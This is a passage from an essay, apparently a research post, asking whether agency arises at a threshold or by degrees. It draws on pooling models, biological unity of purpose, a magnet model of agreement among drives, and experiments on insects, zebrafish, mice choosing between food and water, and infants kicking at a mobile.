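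Lee and colleagues proved that all members can gain under logarithmic pooling if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, two members that differ can't both gain, because the pool's probabilities lie between theirs. If both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose. Linear pooling can't benefit some members without harming others, however many outcomes there are. Some groups have members too incompatible for any choice of weights to benefit them all.

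Other results show why unity at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. A member may gain from joining a group even though one of its own parts loses. For example, a person might benefit from joining a productive team while her desire for sleep loses out. When every member of a pool gains, the pool will still have members that all gain after a small enough change. In the fox's case, by contrast, one swap in a single drive was enough to create or remove a circle.

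The model is a limited guide to how conflict produces an agent. In the example, both members already wanted to stay at home. We can show that two members that mirror each other in this way, with equal weights and three outcomes, both gain only if they share a favourite. The model also assumes that an agent favours what it expects, but a smoker may expect to light another cigarette and wish she wouldn't.

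The model's definition makes every set of probabilities an agent, so we can't use it to find where agency begins either. We can also divide any such agent into any number of different parts, and Lee and colleagues caution that these parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network. But we can use the model to measure how much each part gains from the whole, which is a matter of degree, and to test whether all of them gain, which is all-or-nothing.

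### Unity of purpose in biology

Biologists similarly disagree about when a group of living things counts as one organism. A Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small animals, some of which catch prey while others digest it or reproduce. Ngo's critic used it as an example of parts that work together so closely that we can ignore their separate interests and treat the whole as an ordinary agent.

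Natural selection can favour some groups over others, but it may also favour some members of a group over their neighbours. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen argued that we can describe a group as if it were trying to maximise its own reproductive success only when there is no selection within it. This happens if all its members are genetically identical, or if something completely prevents them from competing to reproduce.

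On this view, the members of a group can cooperate without the group having adaptations of its own. Honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs, and other workers eat most of them. This policing reduces conflict in the colony, but Gardner and Grafen denied that it is an adaptation of the colony. It evolves because the workers' interests differ, and as long as they differ, the colony doesn't meet the condition for having adaptations.

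David Queller and Joan Strassmann took a graded approach in *Beyond society*, also published in 2009. They placed living things on two continuous scales, one for how much their parts cooperate and one for how much they conflict. An organism's parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. A society may have a great deal of both cooperation and conflict, while a loose group has little of either. Using two scales distinguishes cooperation from the absence of conflict, since animals that ignore one another have no conflict but don't form an organism.

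These views are closer than they look. Gardner and Grafen describe when a group exactly fits the mathematics of a single maximiser, and exact fit is all-or-nothing. But a group with very little internal selection may still come close, and Queller and Strassmann's scales can measure how close. The strict condition defines the perfect case, but it gives no reason to treat a colony that narrowly misses it as a mere collection of individuals.

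In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. Some genes threaten this unity because they spread in ways that harm the organisms carrying them. A male mouse normally passes each copy of a gene to about half of his offspring, but a male with one copy of a group of genes called the t haplotype passes it to around nine in ten, even though males that inherit two copies can be sterile.

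Drives can conflict a great deal and still have unity of purpose in this sense. The fox's hunger, fear and curiosity all evolved because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, so they serve the same overall goal even on a night when they draw it to three different places. Conversely, a mouse with the t haplotype has genes that work against each other, but it may still make perfectly consistent choices between cheese and grain.

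## Alignment as a phase transition: the comparison with magnetism

An aggregation rule takes each drive's preferences as given and combines them. But drives may also affect one another, as when fear suppresses hunger. derefr's comparison with magnetism depends on this influence, because the tiny magnets in iron line up by acting on each other. Physicists have a simple equation for this, so we can take the comparison literally and calculate how agreement among the drives would grow.

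### A model of agreement

The physicist Pierre Weiss proposed the model in 1907 to explain Pierre Curie's measurements of how the magnetism of metals such as iron and nickel changes with temperature. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) points out that the model is equivalent to one in which every particle interacts with every other, and that it fits the measurements remarkably well given its simplicity.

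To apply it to drives, suppose that a creature has a huge number of them, and that each favours either going out or staying in. Net agreement, m, is the share of drives that favour going out minus the share that favour staying in. It is 1 if all of them favour going out, −1 if all favour staying in, and 0 if they split evenly. Three quantities determine m:

- J is the support that drives lend each other.
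- h is an outside pull, such as the smell of food from the street.
- T is noise, which makes drives favour one option or the other at random. In a magnet, T is the temperature.

Each drive favours going out with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(Jm + h)/T)). Averaging over all the drives gives

m = tanh((Jm + h)/T)

Here tanh(x) is an S-shaped function that is close to x when x is small and always stays between −1 and 1. The lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) derive this equation. Net agreement appears on both sides because it affects each drive and results from what all the drives favour.

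We can see where the threshold comes from by starting with a small majority. Suppose J is 1, there is no outside pull, and 55 per cent of the drives favour going out, so m is 0.10. If T is 0.5, putting 0.10 into the right-hand side gives 0.20. Repeating the step gives 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and m eventually settles at 0.96. If T is 1.2, the same steps give 0.083, 0.069 and 0.058, and the majority fades. Each step multiplies a small m by about J/T, so agreement can grow only when T is below J.

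| Noise (T) | J = 1, no outside pull | J = 1, outside pull of 0.05 | J = 0, outside pull of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Without an outside pull, agreement starts at a threshold and then grows by degrees. It grows fastest at first. Lowering T from 1 to 0.99 raises m by 0.17, while lowering it further to 0.98 adds only 0.07. Physicists call this a continuous transition because m never jumps from one value to another, although its growth rate changes abruptly at the threshold.

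A slight outside pull (h = 0.05) blurs the threshold. The drives already lean towards going out at T = 1.2, and m rises smoothly as the noise falls. If the drives don't influence each other (J = 0), there is no threshold. Each drive responds to the outside pull separately, and without a pull m stays at 0 however low the noise.

Drives that don't influence each other can still line up suddenly if something outside them changes suddenly. When a fire alarm goes off, nearly all of a person's drives favour leaving the building, and none of them needs to influence the others. In the model, the alarm is a large increase in h. Similarly, the student's hunger and ambition came to favour the same action because someone moved the sandwich. To show that a person's drives have a threshold of their own, we would need a sudden change in agreement without a sudden change in her circumstances. Even that would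 be a threshold in agency only if agency rises and falls with agreement.

### How many parts a threshold needs

The equation is exact only for infinitely many drives. Kadanoff (2009) explains in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* that a finite system, strictly speaking, never has a phase transition. We can calculate all its properties from a sum with one smooth term for each possible arrangement of its parts, and a finite sum of smooth terms is also smooth. As the number of parts grows, the change gets steeper until a casual observer would call it sudden. *Theories of Matter* (2010) adds that the transitions we see in nature look very sharp but are slightly rounded.

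The rounding hardly matters in a piece of iron because it has so many atoms, but it matters a lot in a creature with three drives. In the same model, with J at 1 and no outside pull, three drives all agree with a probability of 0.50 at T = 1.2, 0.56 at T = 1, 0.59 at T = 0.9 and 0.83 at T = 0.5. The probability rises smoothly through T = 1. With a million drives, by contrast, m would stay within 0.005 of zero about 95 per cent of the time at T = 1.2, and would be very close to either 0.53 or −0.53 at T = 0.9. The fox with its hunger, fear and curiosity can therefore become more united as noise falls, but there is no noise level at which it starts to be united.

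Whether there is a threshold depends on which parts influence each other as well as on how many parts there are. If the parts stand in a line and each affects only its two neighbours, there is no threshold at any temperature above zero, however strong the influence, but a square grid of parts does have one. *Spin-Based Modeling of Perception as Emergent from contextualized Internal Evaluation* (2025) applies a magnet model to how an organism evaluates its situation. In that model, the threshold temperature rises with the strength of the links and the number of neighbours each part has.

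A defender of the comparison could reply that each drive consists of many smaller parts. This seems plausible, because a brain has billions of neurons, and physicists have long compared neurons to magnets. *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* describes how John Hopfield connected a theory of memory to the physics of magnets by treating each neuron as either active or inactive and letting it excite or inhibit others. But the parts that line up would then be neurons rather than drives. A threshold among neurons might explain how hunger suddenly comes to dominate the fox's behavior, without showing that the fox becomes an agent when hunger and fear agree.

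Psychologists have applied the model to attitudes, which also have more parts than an agent has drives. *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (2017) tests a model in which a voter's attitude to a candidate is a network of connected elements. A low temperature stands for strong pressure to be consistent, which makes the elements highly correlated. A network with a few dozen elements would still change gradually, though perhaps quickly enough to look like a sudden switch in questionnaire answers.

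### Sudden jumps and hysteresis

The same equation also produces a real jump if we keep the noise low and change the outside pull. Suppose T is 0.5 and m has settled at −0.96, with most drives favouring staying in. As the smell of food gets stronger, h increases, but m rises only slightly at first. At h = 0.27, m is about −0.71. Beyond this point the equation has no solution in which most drives favour staying in, so m jumps to 0.99.

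If the smell then fades, the drives don't switch back. When h returns to zero, m is still 0.96, and it changes sign only if the pull towards staying in exceeds 0.27. This is *hysteresis*, in which the present state depends on past states, so switching forward and back happen at different values of h. With no smell, the creature may be firmly set on either going out or staying in, depending on what happened earlier. At T = 1.2, the state doesn't depend on the past in this way. As h rises from −0.27 to 0.27, m rises smoothly from −0.64 to 0.64, and it retraces the same path when h falls again.

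The amount of hysteresis also depends on how long the system has to settle. *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* describes systems that have settled completely, and their net agreement jumps as soon as h changes sign. A system shows hysteresis when it instead stays in its old state after h changes sign, for as long as that state can sustain itself.

*Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) uses this difference to model a single person's opinion, with high attention corresponding to low temperature. When someone pays little attention to an issue, her opinion follows outside influence smoothly. When she pays close attention, the same influence can leave her either for or against, depending on her starting opinion. This fits the familiar observation that people who care a lot about politics rarely make small changes to their opinions.

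The drives agree strongly both before and after such a jump, and only the action they favour changes. The jump is therefore not the moment when a creature becomes an agent. In this model, a divided creature becomes united continuously, as noise falls.

Drives that support each other strongly are the least responsive to what is happening around them. An outside pull of 0.05 raises m by 0.23 at T = 1.2, by 0.35 at T = 0.99, and by only 0.01 at T = 0.5. At T = 0.5, the drives can hold to a course against a pull of up to 0.27. This might be admirable persistence if the pull is a temptation, or stubbornness if it is a good reason to stop. The creature with the highest m would therefore not always do best on Millgram's test of agency, which is staying on track while remaining open to good reasons to give up.

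Without an outside pull, the drives line up in one direction or the other by accident. The equation favours neither 0.96 nor −0.96, so a small early majority determines the direction. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* uses it to model how an organism weighs several goals and chooses a combination of them. Its examples include mate choice and bacteria moving towards or away from chemicals. Symmetry breaking shows how something can settle a choice that its surroundings leave open, but a cooling piece of iron does this too, so an account of agency needs to explain what an organism adds.

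### A margin that keeps an animal on task

A simple rule for choosing what to do can produce hysteresis, even in a system with few parts and no mutual support between drives. PSI, a theory of motivation that Dietrich Dörner's group at the University of Bamberg developed as a design for artificial agents, has such a rule.

PSI treats each need as a leaky tank that the agent tries to keep full. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022) describes a simulation in which agents need energy, company, certainty, competence and freedom from pain. A motive combines a need with a plan for meeting it. To find a motive's strength, the agent multiplies together how far the tank is below its target, how important the need is and how much the plan should help. It then adds any urgency, such as when food is nearby, and multiplies the result by its confidence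 in the plan.

If a hungry and thirsty animal always acted on its strongest motive, it might take one bite, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, walk to the stream, take one sip, and walk back to its food. Volkmer and Alsabah call this "motive fluttering". A rival motive replaces the current one only if it is stronger by more than a fixed margin, which is meant to prevent this switching.

Suppose hunger has a constant strength of 1.0 and the margin is 0.3. An animal that is eating will switch to drinking only when its thirst rises above 1.3, and will switch back only when its thirst falls below 0.7. If its thirst is 1.1, we can't tell from its needs alone whether it is eating or drinking.

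Volkmer and Alsabah found that a margin of 0.02 was enough in their simulation. Suppose an agent is looking for food, and its energy is 0.4 below target. Energy has an importance of 2, so the need counts as 0.8. If the plan to find food would help by 0.5 and the agent's confidence in it is 0.7, this motive has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. The agent is also 0.6 below its target for company, which has an importance of 1, so that need counts as 0.6. If a plan to meet a friend would help by 0.6 and the agent's confidence in it is 0.8, that motive has a strength of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288. Meeting the friend is the stronger motive, but only by 0.008, which is less than the margin, so the agent keeps looking for food.

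The margin gives even an agent with two drives some of what people look for in a unified agent, because it finishes what it starts even though its drives conflict as much as before. This persistence comes in degrees, because the margin can be larger or smaller. More persistence is not always better, since an animal with a margin of 5 might die of thirst beside a pile of food. The rule also shows that hysteresis in behaviour is poor evidence for a phase transition, since a single comparison between two numbers can produce it.

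### How a whole can do better than its parts

The magnet model measures how far the parts agree. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), Richard Watson, who studies complex systems at the University of Southampton, instead judges a whole by how well it serves its parts. He considers the whole more of an agent than its parts if its organisation lets them get more of what they already pursue than they otherwise would, and he avoids drawing a line between agents and other things.

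Watson starts with a ball rolling downhill. It stops in the first hollow, even if there is a much deeper valley beyond the next ridge, because it would have to go uphill for a while to get there. If many balls on separate slopes are connected so that one can't move down without pushing another up, some of them get stuck. Watson calls this frustration, and it corresponds to internal conflict between drives. The system does better if its frustration can increase for a time and end up lower.

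An invented example shows how this could happen without a plan. Six friends live in two flats, three in each, and every Friday each friend chooses between the cinema and a bar. A friend gains 1 point for each flatmate who makes the same choice and loses 1 for each who doesn't. For friends in the other flat, the gain or loss is half a point each. The friends start with random choices, then reconsider one at a time in random order, switching whenever that would raise their score.

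If all six choose the same place, each scores 3.5. But one flat may settle on the cinema and the other on the bar. Each friend then scores 0.5, gaining 2 points for agreeing with their flatmates and losing 1.5 for disagreeing with the other flat. Anyone who switched alone would score −0.5, so nobody switches. Across all 64 possible starting points, the friends all end up in the same place 7 times in 8 and in this deadlock the rest of the time.

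Watson's solution is *Hebbian learning*, a process first proposed for neurons, in which connections between parts that often act alike grow stronger. Flatmates always end up making the same choice. Friends in different flats do so on seven Fridays in eight, so the links between them grow three-quarters as fast. By the time the links between flatmates have grown from 1 to 3, those between the flats have grown from 0.5 to 2. In a deadlock, a friend's two flatmates now exert a total pull of 6, equal to that of the three friends in the other flat. After a little more growth, the first friend to reconsider will switch, and the rest of the flat will follow.

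On the original points, that friend's score falls from 0.5 to −0.5 before it rises to 3.5. Watson regards this as delayed gratification and a mark of goal-directed behaviour. None of the friends planned it, and each was only following habits formed on earlier Fridays. Their average score rises from 3.125 to 3.5, and Watson would measure gains like this. So although the deadlock disappears at a threshold, how much better the group serves its members is a matter of degree.

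This kind of learning helps here because the better outcome was already the more common one, which Watson argues is usual when each constraint on a system involves only a few parts. If deadlocks had been more common, habit would have made them harder to escape. Someone who has usually settled the conflict between worry and tiredness by drinking may strengthen that pattern in the same way. Watson also thinks genuine problem-solving requires finding good outcomes the system has never reached before, not just returning to past ones. He says networks can do this by generalising from experience, but the six friends don't.

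Watson's measure has an advantage over net agreement, because parts can help each other by acting differently. *Can Government Be Self-Organized?* applies a model of this kind to the ancient Mexican city of Teotihuacan and includes negative links between units that do better when they make opposite choices. Drives may also do better by taking turns. If the fox waits in the hedge until the dog falls asleep and then eats the dog food, both its hunger and its fear do well over the evening, though its hunger does badly for the first hour.

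But the measure has no clear lower end. Watson accepts that a ball with momentum can sometimes roll through a hollow and reach a deeper one, which puts it slightly above zero on his scale, though few people would call it an agent. He also admits that the result depends on how we divide a system into parts and which goals we assign to them. We could make the fox look like more of an agent by assigning it drives that a nap in the hedge would satisfy.

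Some critics reject this way of talking about organisms altogether. *Biological agency* argues that it is unsound to claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms. This objection applies less to Watson than to others, because he assumes that a full mechanical account of the system may exist. He adds that such an account explains how the parts work together now, but that we need the history of the whole system to explain why they came to be organised that way.

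### Where the comparison fails

The tiny magnets in the model are interchangeable, while drives differ in kind and strength. Net agreement counts each part equally, so a creature with one overwhelming drive and nine faint ones that oppose it would have an m of −0.8, even though the overwhelming drive would probably determine what it did. We could weight each drive, but we would then need a way to compare the strength of hunger with that of curiosity. Most drives can also push toward any of more than two actions.

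Drives can also weaken each other. If ambition strengthens curiosity, curiosity strengthens the desire for company, and the desire for company weakens ambition, no arrangement satisfies all three links. *Spin glasses* are magnets with a similar mixture of supporting and opposing links. They can get stuck in many different states, none of which satisfies every link. A person's drives may resemble a spin glass more than a piece of iron, in which case derefr's picture of a colony lining up behind one goal would be the exception.

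It is also unclear what T would be in a person. In one model of attitudes it stands for inattention, and in another for weak pressure to be consistent. Either can occur without the other, since someone can attend closely to a subject on which she feels no need to be consistent. Until we can measure noise and mutual support separately from the agreement they are meant to explain, almost any pattern of agreement will fit the equation for some value of J/T. A related spin model, tested on insects and fish, makes predictions about movement that experiments could contradict.

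Finally, drives can agree without producing action, just as a fully magnetised piece of iron can lie on a table for years. The equation has no term for propensity to act, so a creature whose drives agree would still need them to be strong enough for it to start acting, as the student did with her essay. The strength needed to act would be a second threshold, separate from the one at which agreement begins.

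## Experiments on animals with conflicting goals and on infants

Researchers can track an animal's heading at every moment as it moves towards a target, so spin models of movement are easier to test than spin models of drives in general. Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) built a spin model of movement in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* and tested it on fruit flies, desert locusts and young zebrafish.

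### Choosing between identical targets

In their model, the brain consists of spins that are either on or off. Each spin stands permanently for one target and pulls the animal towards that target while it is on. The animal moves in the average direction of all the active spins. Spins for the same target support each other. Spins for different targets support or suppress each other, depending on the angle between the targets from where the animal is:

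J = cos(π(θ/π)^ν)

Here J is the support between two spins (negative values mean suppression), θ is the angle in radians, and ν is a constant that describes how the brain represents directions. Support turns into suppression at 90 degrees if ν is 1 and at 45 degrees if ν is 0.5.

The angle grows as the animal approaches. Suppose two pillars stand five metres apart, and a locust walks towards the midpoint. The angle between them is 60 degrees when the locust is 4.3 metres from the midpoint, 90 degrees at 2.5 metres and 120 degrees at 1.4 metres. At first both groups of spins are active, and the locust heads for the gap. Eventually the groups suppress each other so strongly that one switches the other off, and the locust turns sharply towards one pillar.

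With three pillars, the model predicts two sharp turns. The animal first drops one of the outer pillars and heads between the other two, then chooses one of them. If the brain only added up the pulls toward the pillars, without any suppression, the animal would make no sharp turns. The left and right pulls would tend to cancel, and the animal would usually end up at the middle pillar.

To test this, the researchers put 60 flies and 156 locusts in virtual reality, showing each insect two or three identical black pillars in a white landscape. Both species tend to move towards tall dark objects, which may be places to land or signs of plants. Most of the insects that chose a pillar started out in the average direction of the pillars and then turned abruptly. Flies turned when the pillars were about 110 degrees apart from their viewpoint, and locusts when they were about 90 degrees apart. They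 could see the pillars as separate long before that, since flies can distinguish directions about 8 degrees apart and locusts about 2 degrees. Their headings before the turn pointed at the gap between pillars, so they were not glancing back and forth from one to another.

When the researchers scrambled the tracks by swapping sideways positions between them, a fork rarely fitted the scrambled tracks as well as it fitted the real ones (p < 0.01). With three pillars, the insects made two either-or choices in a row, as the model predicts.

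About 30 per cent of the insects instead went straight to a pillar. Sridhar and colleagues left these direct tracks out of the published maps of the insects' movements, but report that including them does not change the conclusions. In the model, a low ν produces direct tracks. Some insects may also have a built-in preference for one side, since another study found that about a quarter of flies strongly favoured left or right in a Y-shaped maze.

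The zebrafish followed virtual fish that swam side by side. When two virtual fish were close together, a real fish swam between them, and when they were far apart, it followed one of them. The most informative test used three virtual fish, two of them 3 centimetres apart and the third 9 centimetres from its nearer neighbour. Real fish either swam between the close pair or followed the third fish, spending about equal time on each. If each virtual fish had counted separately, real fish should have spent more time with the pair. The result suggests that they treated the pair as a single option, as the model predicts.

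### What later analysis changes

Gorbonos, Gov and Couzin (2023), in *The Geometrical Structure of Bifurcations During Spatial Decision-Making*, solved the model for a very large number of spins and a very slow animal. They found that at low noise there is a range of angles at which the animal can either keep heading for the gap or go to one pillar, so the switch shows hysteresis. Above a certain noise level, the switch is continuous.

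We can use their equations to calculate how far apart the pillars can be before an animal can't keep heading for the gap. With noise at 0.2, the value in their main examples, the limit is about 135 degrees for a ν of 1 and about 102 degrees for a ν of 0.5, the value that fits most of the animals. The second limit lies between the angles for locusts and flies, which is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the researchers estimated ν from the same experiments.

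In the equations, 94 per cent of the spins in each group are on at the limit. After the switch, nearly all the winning group's spins are on, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the losing group's.

An animal in this model can move smoothly at every moment and still never reach a goal. With four pillars and a ν of 1, some arrangements lead it through an endless series of forks that form loops, so it never reaches the middle pillars. A lower ν or enough noise lets it escape. Gorbonos and colleagues suggest that animals evolved to represent directions in a way that prevents such indecision. Their suggestion is speculative, but the loops show that whether a divided system reaches a goal can depend on how its parts influence each other, even when the conflict is between the same options.

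Moving toward the space between two targets may also be useful. Near the point where the animal's path turns toward one of them, a very small difference between the targets can determine which one it chooses, so a period of favoring neither could help it find the better option. Sridhar and colleagues expected animals that take direct paths to decide faster but less accurately, but had not yet tested this.

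Strickland and Bernoff (2026), in *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size*, added the width of the pillars, which the original model had ignored, and compared the results with the original tracks. With two pillars, the simulated paths still forked. With three pillars and little noise, simulated animals started towards one side but mostly came back to the middle pillar. The flies had chosen the middle pillar about half the time and each outer pillar about a quarter of the time, the proportions that two even either-or choices would produce. Strickland and Bernoff could reproduce these proportions by adding noise when the animal was undecided and adjusting other settings, but they could not reproduce the locusts' choices, 71 per cent of which were for an outer pillar. They suggest that a model of smooth movement may suit locusts badly, because locusts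 stop and start. The evidence for a single fork is therefore stronger than the evidence that animals turn every choice into a series of either-or choices.

Another model can explain the fork. *Harmonic Theory of Behavior* (2026) derives sharp turns from a mathematical decomposition of the directions an animal could go, without a separate decision module or threshold. We may not be able to tell from the paths alone which model is right.

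The fork also depends on the targets being equal. *From Vision to Decision* (2026), which uses a similar model for autonomous navigation, shows that unequal inputs replace the symmetric fork with one that favours the stronger option. A person's drives are rarely exactly equal, so we should expect biased choices more often than ties broken by noise.

But the conflict in these experiments was between two ways of satisfying one drive, not between two drives. Each insect had the same reason to approach every pillar, and each zebrafish had the same reason to follow every virtual fish. To learn what happens when an animal needs two different things, we need a different experiment.

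### Hungry and thirsty mice

Aristotle wondered whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would be stuck halfway between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) put mice in this position hundreds of times in a row.

The experimenters restricted the food and water of 15 mice and ran 22 sessions in total. In each session, they held a mouse's head still in front of two spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. After one odour, the mouse could get about five microlitres from whichever spout it licked first. After another odour, neither food nor water was available. The mouse did not know which odour would come next, or exactly when. Each session continued until the mouse had had enough of both food and water.

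The researchers considered three patterns the mouse's choices might follow. It might satisfy one need completely before turning to the other. It might always serve its greater need, and then alternate regularly once the needs were about equal. Or it might choose at random each time.

The mice's behaviour fitted none of these patterns. They made the same choice many times in a row, then suddenly switched. When the two needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. If the probability of repeating is 0.93, a mouse that has just drunk has a 48 per cent chance of choosing water the next ten times as well. If the probability were 0.5, that chance would be 0.1 per cent.

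The lengths of these runs varied as they would if the mouse had the same chance of switching at every choice, about 6 per cent, which gives an average run of 16. This is evidence against a simple version of Volkmer and Alsabah's fixed margin, in which a mouse switches to water whenever its thirst exceeds its hunger by a set amount. Under that rule, the runs should have been fairly similar in length.

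The share of water choices still rose steadily as thirst increased relative to hunger. This is compatible with long runs of the same choice. In an invented example, a mouse that repeats either choice with a probability of 0.93 will choose water half the time in the long run. If it becomes somewhat thirstier, it might repeat water with a probability of 0.95 and food with a probability of 0.91. Its runs would then average 20 choices for water and 11 for food, so 64 per cent of its choices would be for water. A small change in the probability of switching produces a much larger change in what the mouse consumes, but we still can't predict when it will switch.

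One weakness is that the researchers inferred hunger and thirst from the mice's choices instead of measuring them directly. They defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the amount of water it would go on to drink before it stopped, and defined its hunger in the same way. This makes it less surprising that thirst predicts drinking. But neither this definition nor the restraint explains the long runs, since mice that could move freely behaved the same way, even though they had to cross a box back and forth for every reward.

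### How the brain holds a goal

The researchers also recorded from many brain regions at once in seven mice. In a typical session, about 20 per cent of the neurons fired differently in the second before the odour appeared, depending on what the mouse was about to choose. At that point the mouse did not yet know it would have a choice. The first author told Stanford University (2023) that the mouse's brain is "constantly broadcasting its current goal".

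This activity predicted the next choice equally well after a trial with no reward, which suggests it was not just a record of the last reward. It also became less predictive just before a switch, whereas a record of the last reward should have stayed the same. Because food was always on one side and water on the other, the activity could instead have reflected which way the mouse was preparing to lick. Small movements did predict the next choice, but not as well as the neurons did.

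The researchers explain their results with an *energy landscape*, an imaginary surface on which the state of the brain moves like a ball. Hunger and thirst each make a hollow, and the stronger the need, the deeper its hollow. The slope pulls the ball downhill while noise pushes it in random directions. If the ball is in the water hollow when the odour appears, the mouse drinks. As the mouse drinks, that hollow gets shallower, so noise can carry the ball out more easily. Once the ball crosses the ridge between the hollows, it quickly rolls into the other one.

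This explains why equally strong needs do not leave the mouse stuck. The ball is nearly always in one of the two hollows before a choice comes up, and if it is on the ridge, noise soon pushes it off. The researchers used the mice's choices to estimate the weight of the slope, the weight of the noise, and the importance of hunger and thirst relative to other needs. Simulations with these estimates reproduced the lengths of the runs and the effect of relative need. The model also predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch after a longer wait, even if its needs stay the same, because noise has more time to move the ball. The mice's choices followed this pattern loosely (R² = 0.41).

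To test causation, the researchers used light to activate neurons that normally detect thirst. In mice that were neither hungry nor thirsty, ten seconds of light sometimes started a bout of drinking. It sometimes made mice that were only hungry switch from food to water. Both effects continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off. The model predicts this, because artificial thirst deepens the water hollow for a while without forcing the ball into it.

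In another test, the researchers activated the same neurons with no spouts or odours present. Brain activity moved towards the pattern that later preceded water choices, then slowly returned. Because there was nothing to lick, the pattern is less likely to have only reflected preparation to lick to one side. But each of these tests used only two mice. The researchers also recorded from a small part of the brain, so they may have missed a region that controls the switches.

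Later work has identified more of the brain circuits behind individual drives but has not settled how they combine. Max Planck Neuroscience describes a 2025 study that found distinct circuits for eating and drinking in the central amygdala of mice, and says it is still an open question how the brain manages competing needs simultaneously. The Transmitter reports that activating hunger neurons makes even well-fed mice eat, and sometimes, but not always, overrides fear, thirst and the need for company. Strengthening one drive therefore does not guarantee that the animal will act on it.

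### Winning and agreeing

A drive *wins* when it determines what the animal does, and drives *agree* when they favour the same action. The two are easy to confuse because both can produce steady behaviour. A mouse that is only thirsty will keep drinking, and so will a mouse with hunger and thirst both at 5 if it is in the middle of a run of water choices. Both may choose water ten times in a row, but on the alignment measure from the student's evening, the first mouse scores 1 and the second scores 0.5.

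We can tell them apart by checking whether the losing drive still affects behaviour. In the second mouse, hunger makes each repeat choice of water slightly less likely, and eventually the mouse returns to the food. Thirst determined its choices for a while, but hunger never pushed it towards the water spout.

The researchers salted the liquid food so that it would relieve as little thirst as possible. A single liquid that was both food and drink might have made the mice's drives agree. Comparing equally hungry and thirsty mice under both arrangements could show whether agreement adds anything to an animal's agency. If mice with the single liquid worked harder for it, or were harder to distract, agreement would matter in addition to one drive winning over the other. None of the experiments here made this comparison.

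The same distinction applies to the insects. In the magnet model from the previous section, a drive that favours staying in can come to favour going out. In the model of Sridhar and colleagues, a spin for the left pillar can be switched off but can never become a spin for the right one. Despite the resemblance to magnetism, the insect therefore turns suddenly because one group of spins prevails, not because both groups come to favour the same pillar.

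Before the turn, an insect that heads for the gap moves in a single direction that neither group of spins would produce on its own. So it can move coherently even when neither group dominates, because its brain combines the two pulls into one heading.

A defender of derefr's view could reply that the mice did show plenty of agreement, because neurons in many brain regions encoded the same upcoming choice. Perhaps a mouse is an agent because so many of its parts pursue one goal at a time. This seems the best version of the view, and the data are compatible with it, but it gives up the claim that the drives themselves must agree. A mouse can have a single goal throughout its brain while a strong need continues to oppose it, so its unity comes from how its brain settles on a goal.

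A mouse may have something like a constitution even if its goal depends partly on noise, though Korsgaard might disagree. Noise affects only when the mouse switches goals. Its needs determine which goals it can switch to and how long it tends to pursue them. Mice that had had enough food and water mostly ignored the odour, and a mouse that was only thirsty mostly drank.

The mouse's sudden switches, like the student's switches between parties and essays, give little support to the all-or-nothing view of agency, because the mouse pursues a goal of its own both before and after each switch. Its brain carries no clear goal while the ball is crossing the ridge, but the crossing is quick, and if an odour appears at that moment the mouse can still lick one of the spouts and get something it needs. This is a reason to doubt that its agency lapses during the crossing.

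The landscape also separates readiness to act from the balance between drives, as the first reader on LessWrong did. Besides the zones for food and water, it has a zone in which the mouse seeks neither. At the start of a session, the hollows for food and water may be equally deep because both needs are strong, and the mouse acts. Near the end, the needs may still be balanced, but both hollows are shallow and the mouse stops responding.

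How steadily the mouse acts is also a matter of degree, and depends on how steep the slope is relative to the noise. The mouse would keep changing its goal if there were too much noise, and would get stuck in one hollow and neglect its other need if there were too little.

### Infants and a mobile

In *On the emergence of agency*, Sloan and Kelso (2022) tried to observe the beginning of purposeful action in infants three to four months old, whereas the mice and insects were already pursuing goals when the experiments began. The journal version, *Meaning from movement and stillness* (Sloan, Jones and Kelso, 2023), describes the same experiment and adds detail on how the infants differed.

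Researchers placed 16 infants on their backs under a mobile and recorded their movements in four phases. The mobile stayed still for up to two minutes. An experimenter then made it turn for up to two more minutes, regardless of what the infant did. Next, the researchers used ribbons to tie one of the infant's feet to a sensor for up to six minutes, so that kicking turned the mobile and harder kicks turned it faster. Finally, they removed the ribbons, and the mobile stayed still.

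Researchers had long known that infants kick more in the third phase, and the usual explanation is that a moving mobile rewards kicking. Sloan and colleagues question this explanation because foot movement fell by 34 per cent when the experimenter turned the mobile. The table shows how far the connected foot moved on average in the later phases.

| Period | Metres per minute |
|---|---|
| Experimenter turns the mobile | 6.07 |
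| First minute with the ribbons | 6.42 |
| Most active minute with the ribbons | 10.12 |
| After the ribbons come off | 10.30 |

The researchers suggest that infants kept kicking without the ribbons because they expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get it moving again. That is plausible, but the infants might also have become restless after several minutes in the crib. A comparison group whose mobile moved independently for the whole session would help distinguish these explanations. The figure for the most active minute is also hard to interpret, because an infant who kicked at random would have one minute more active than the first.

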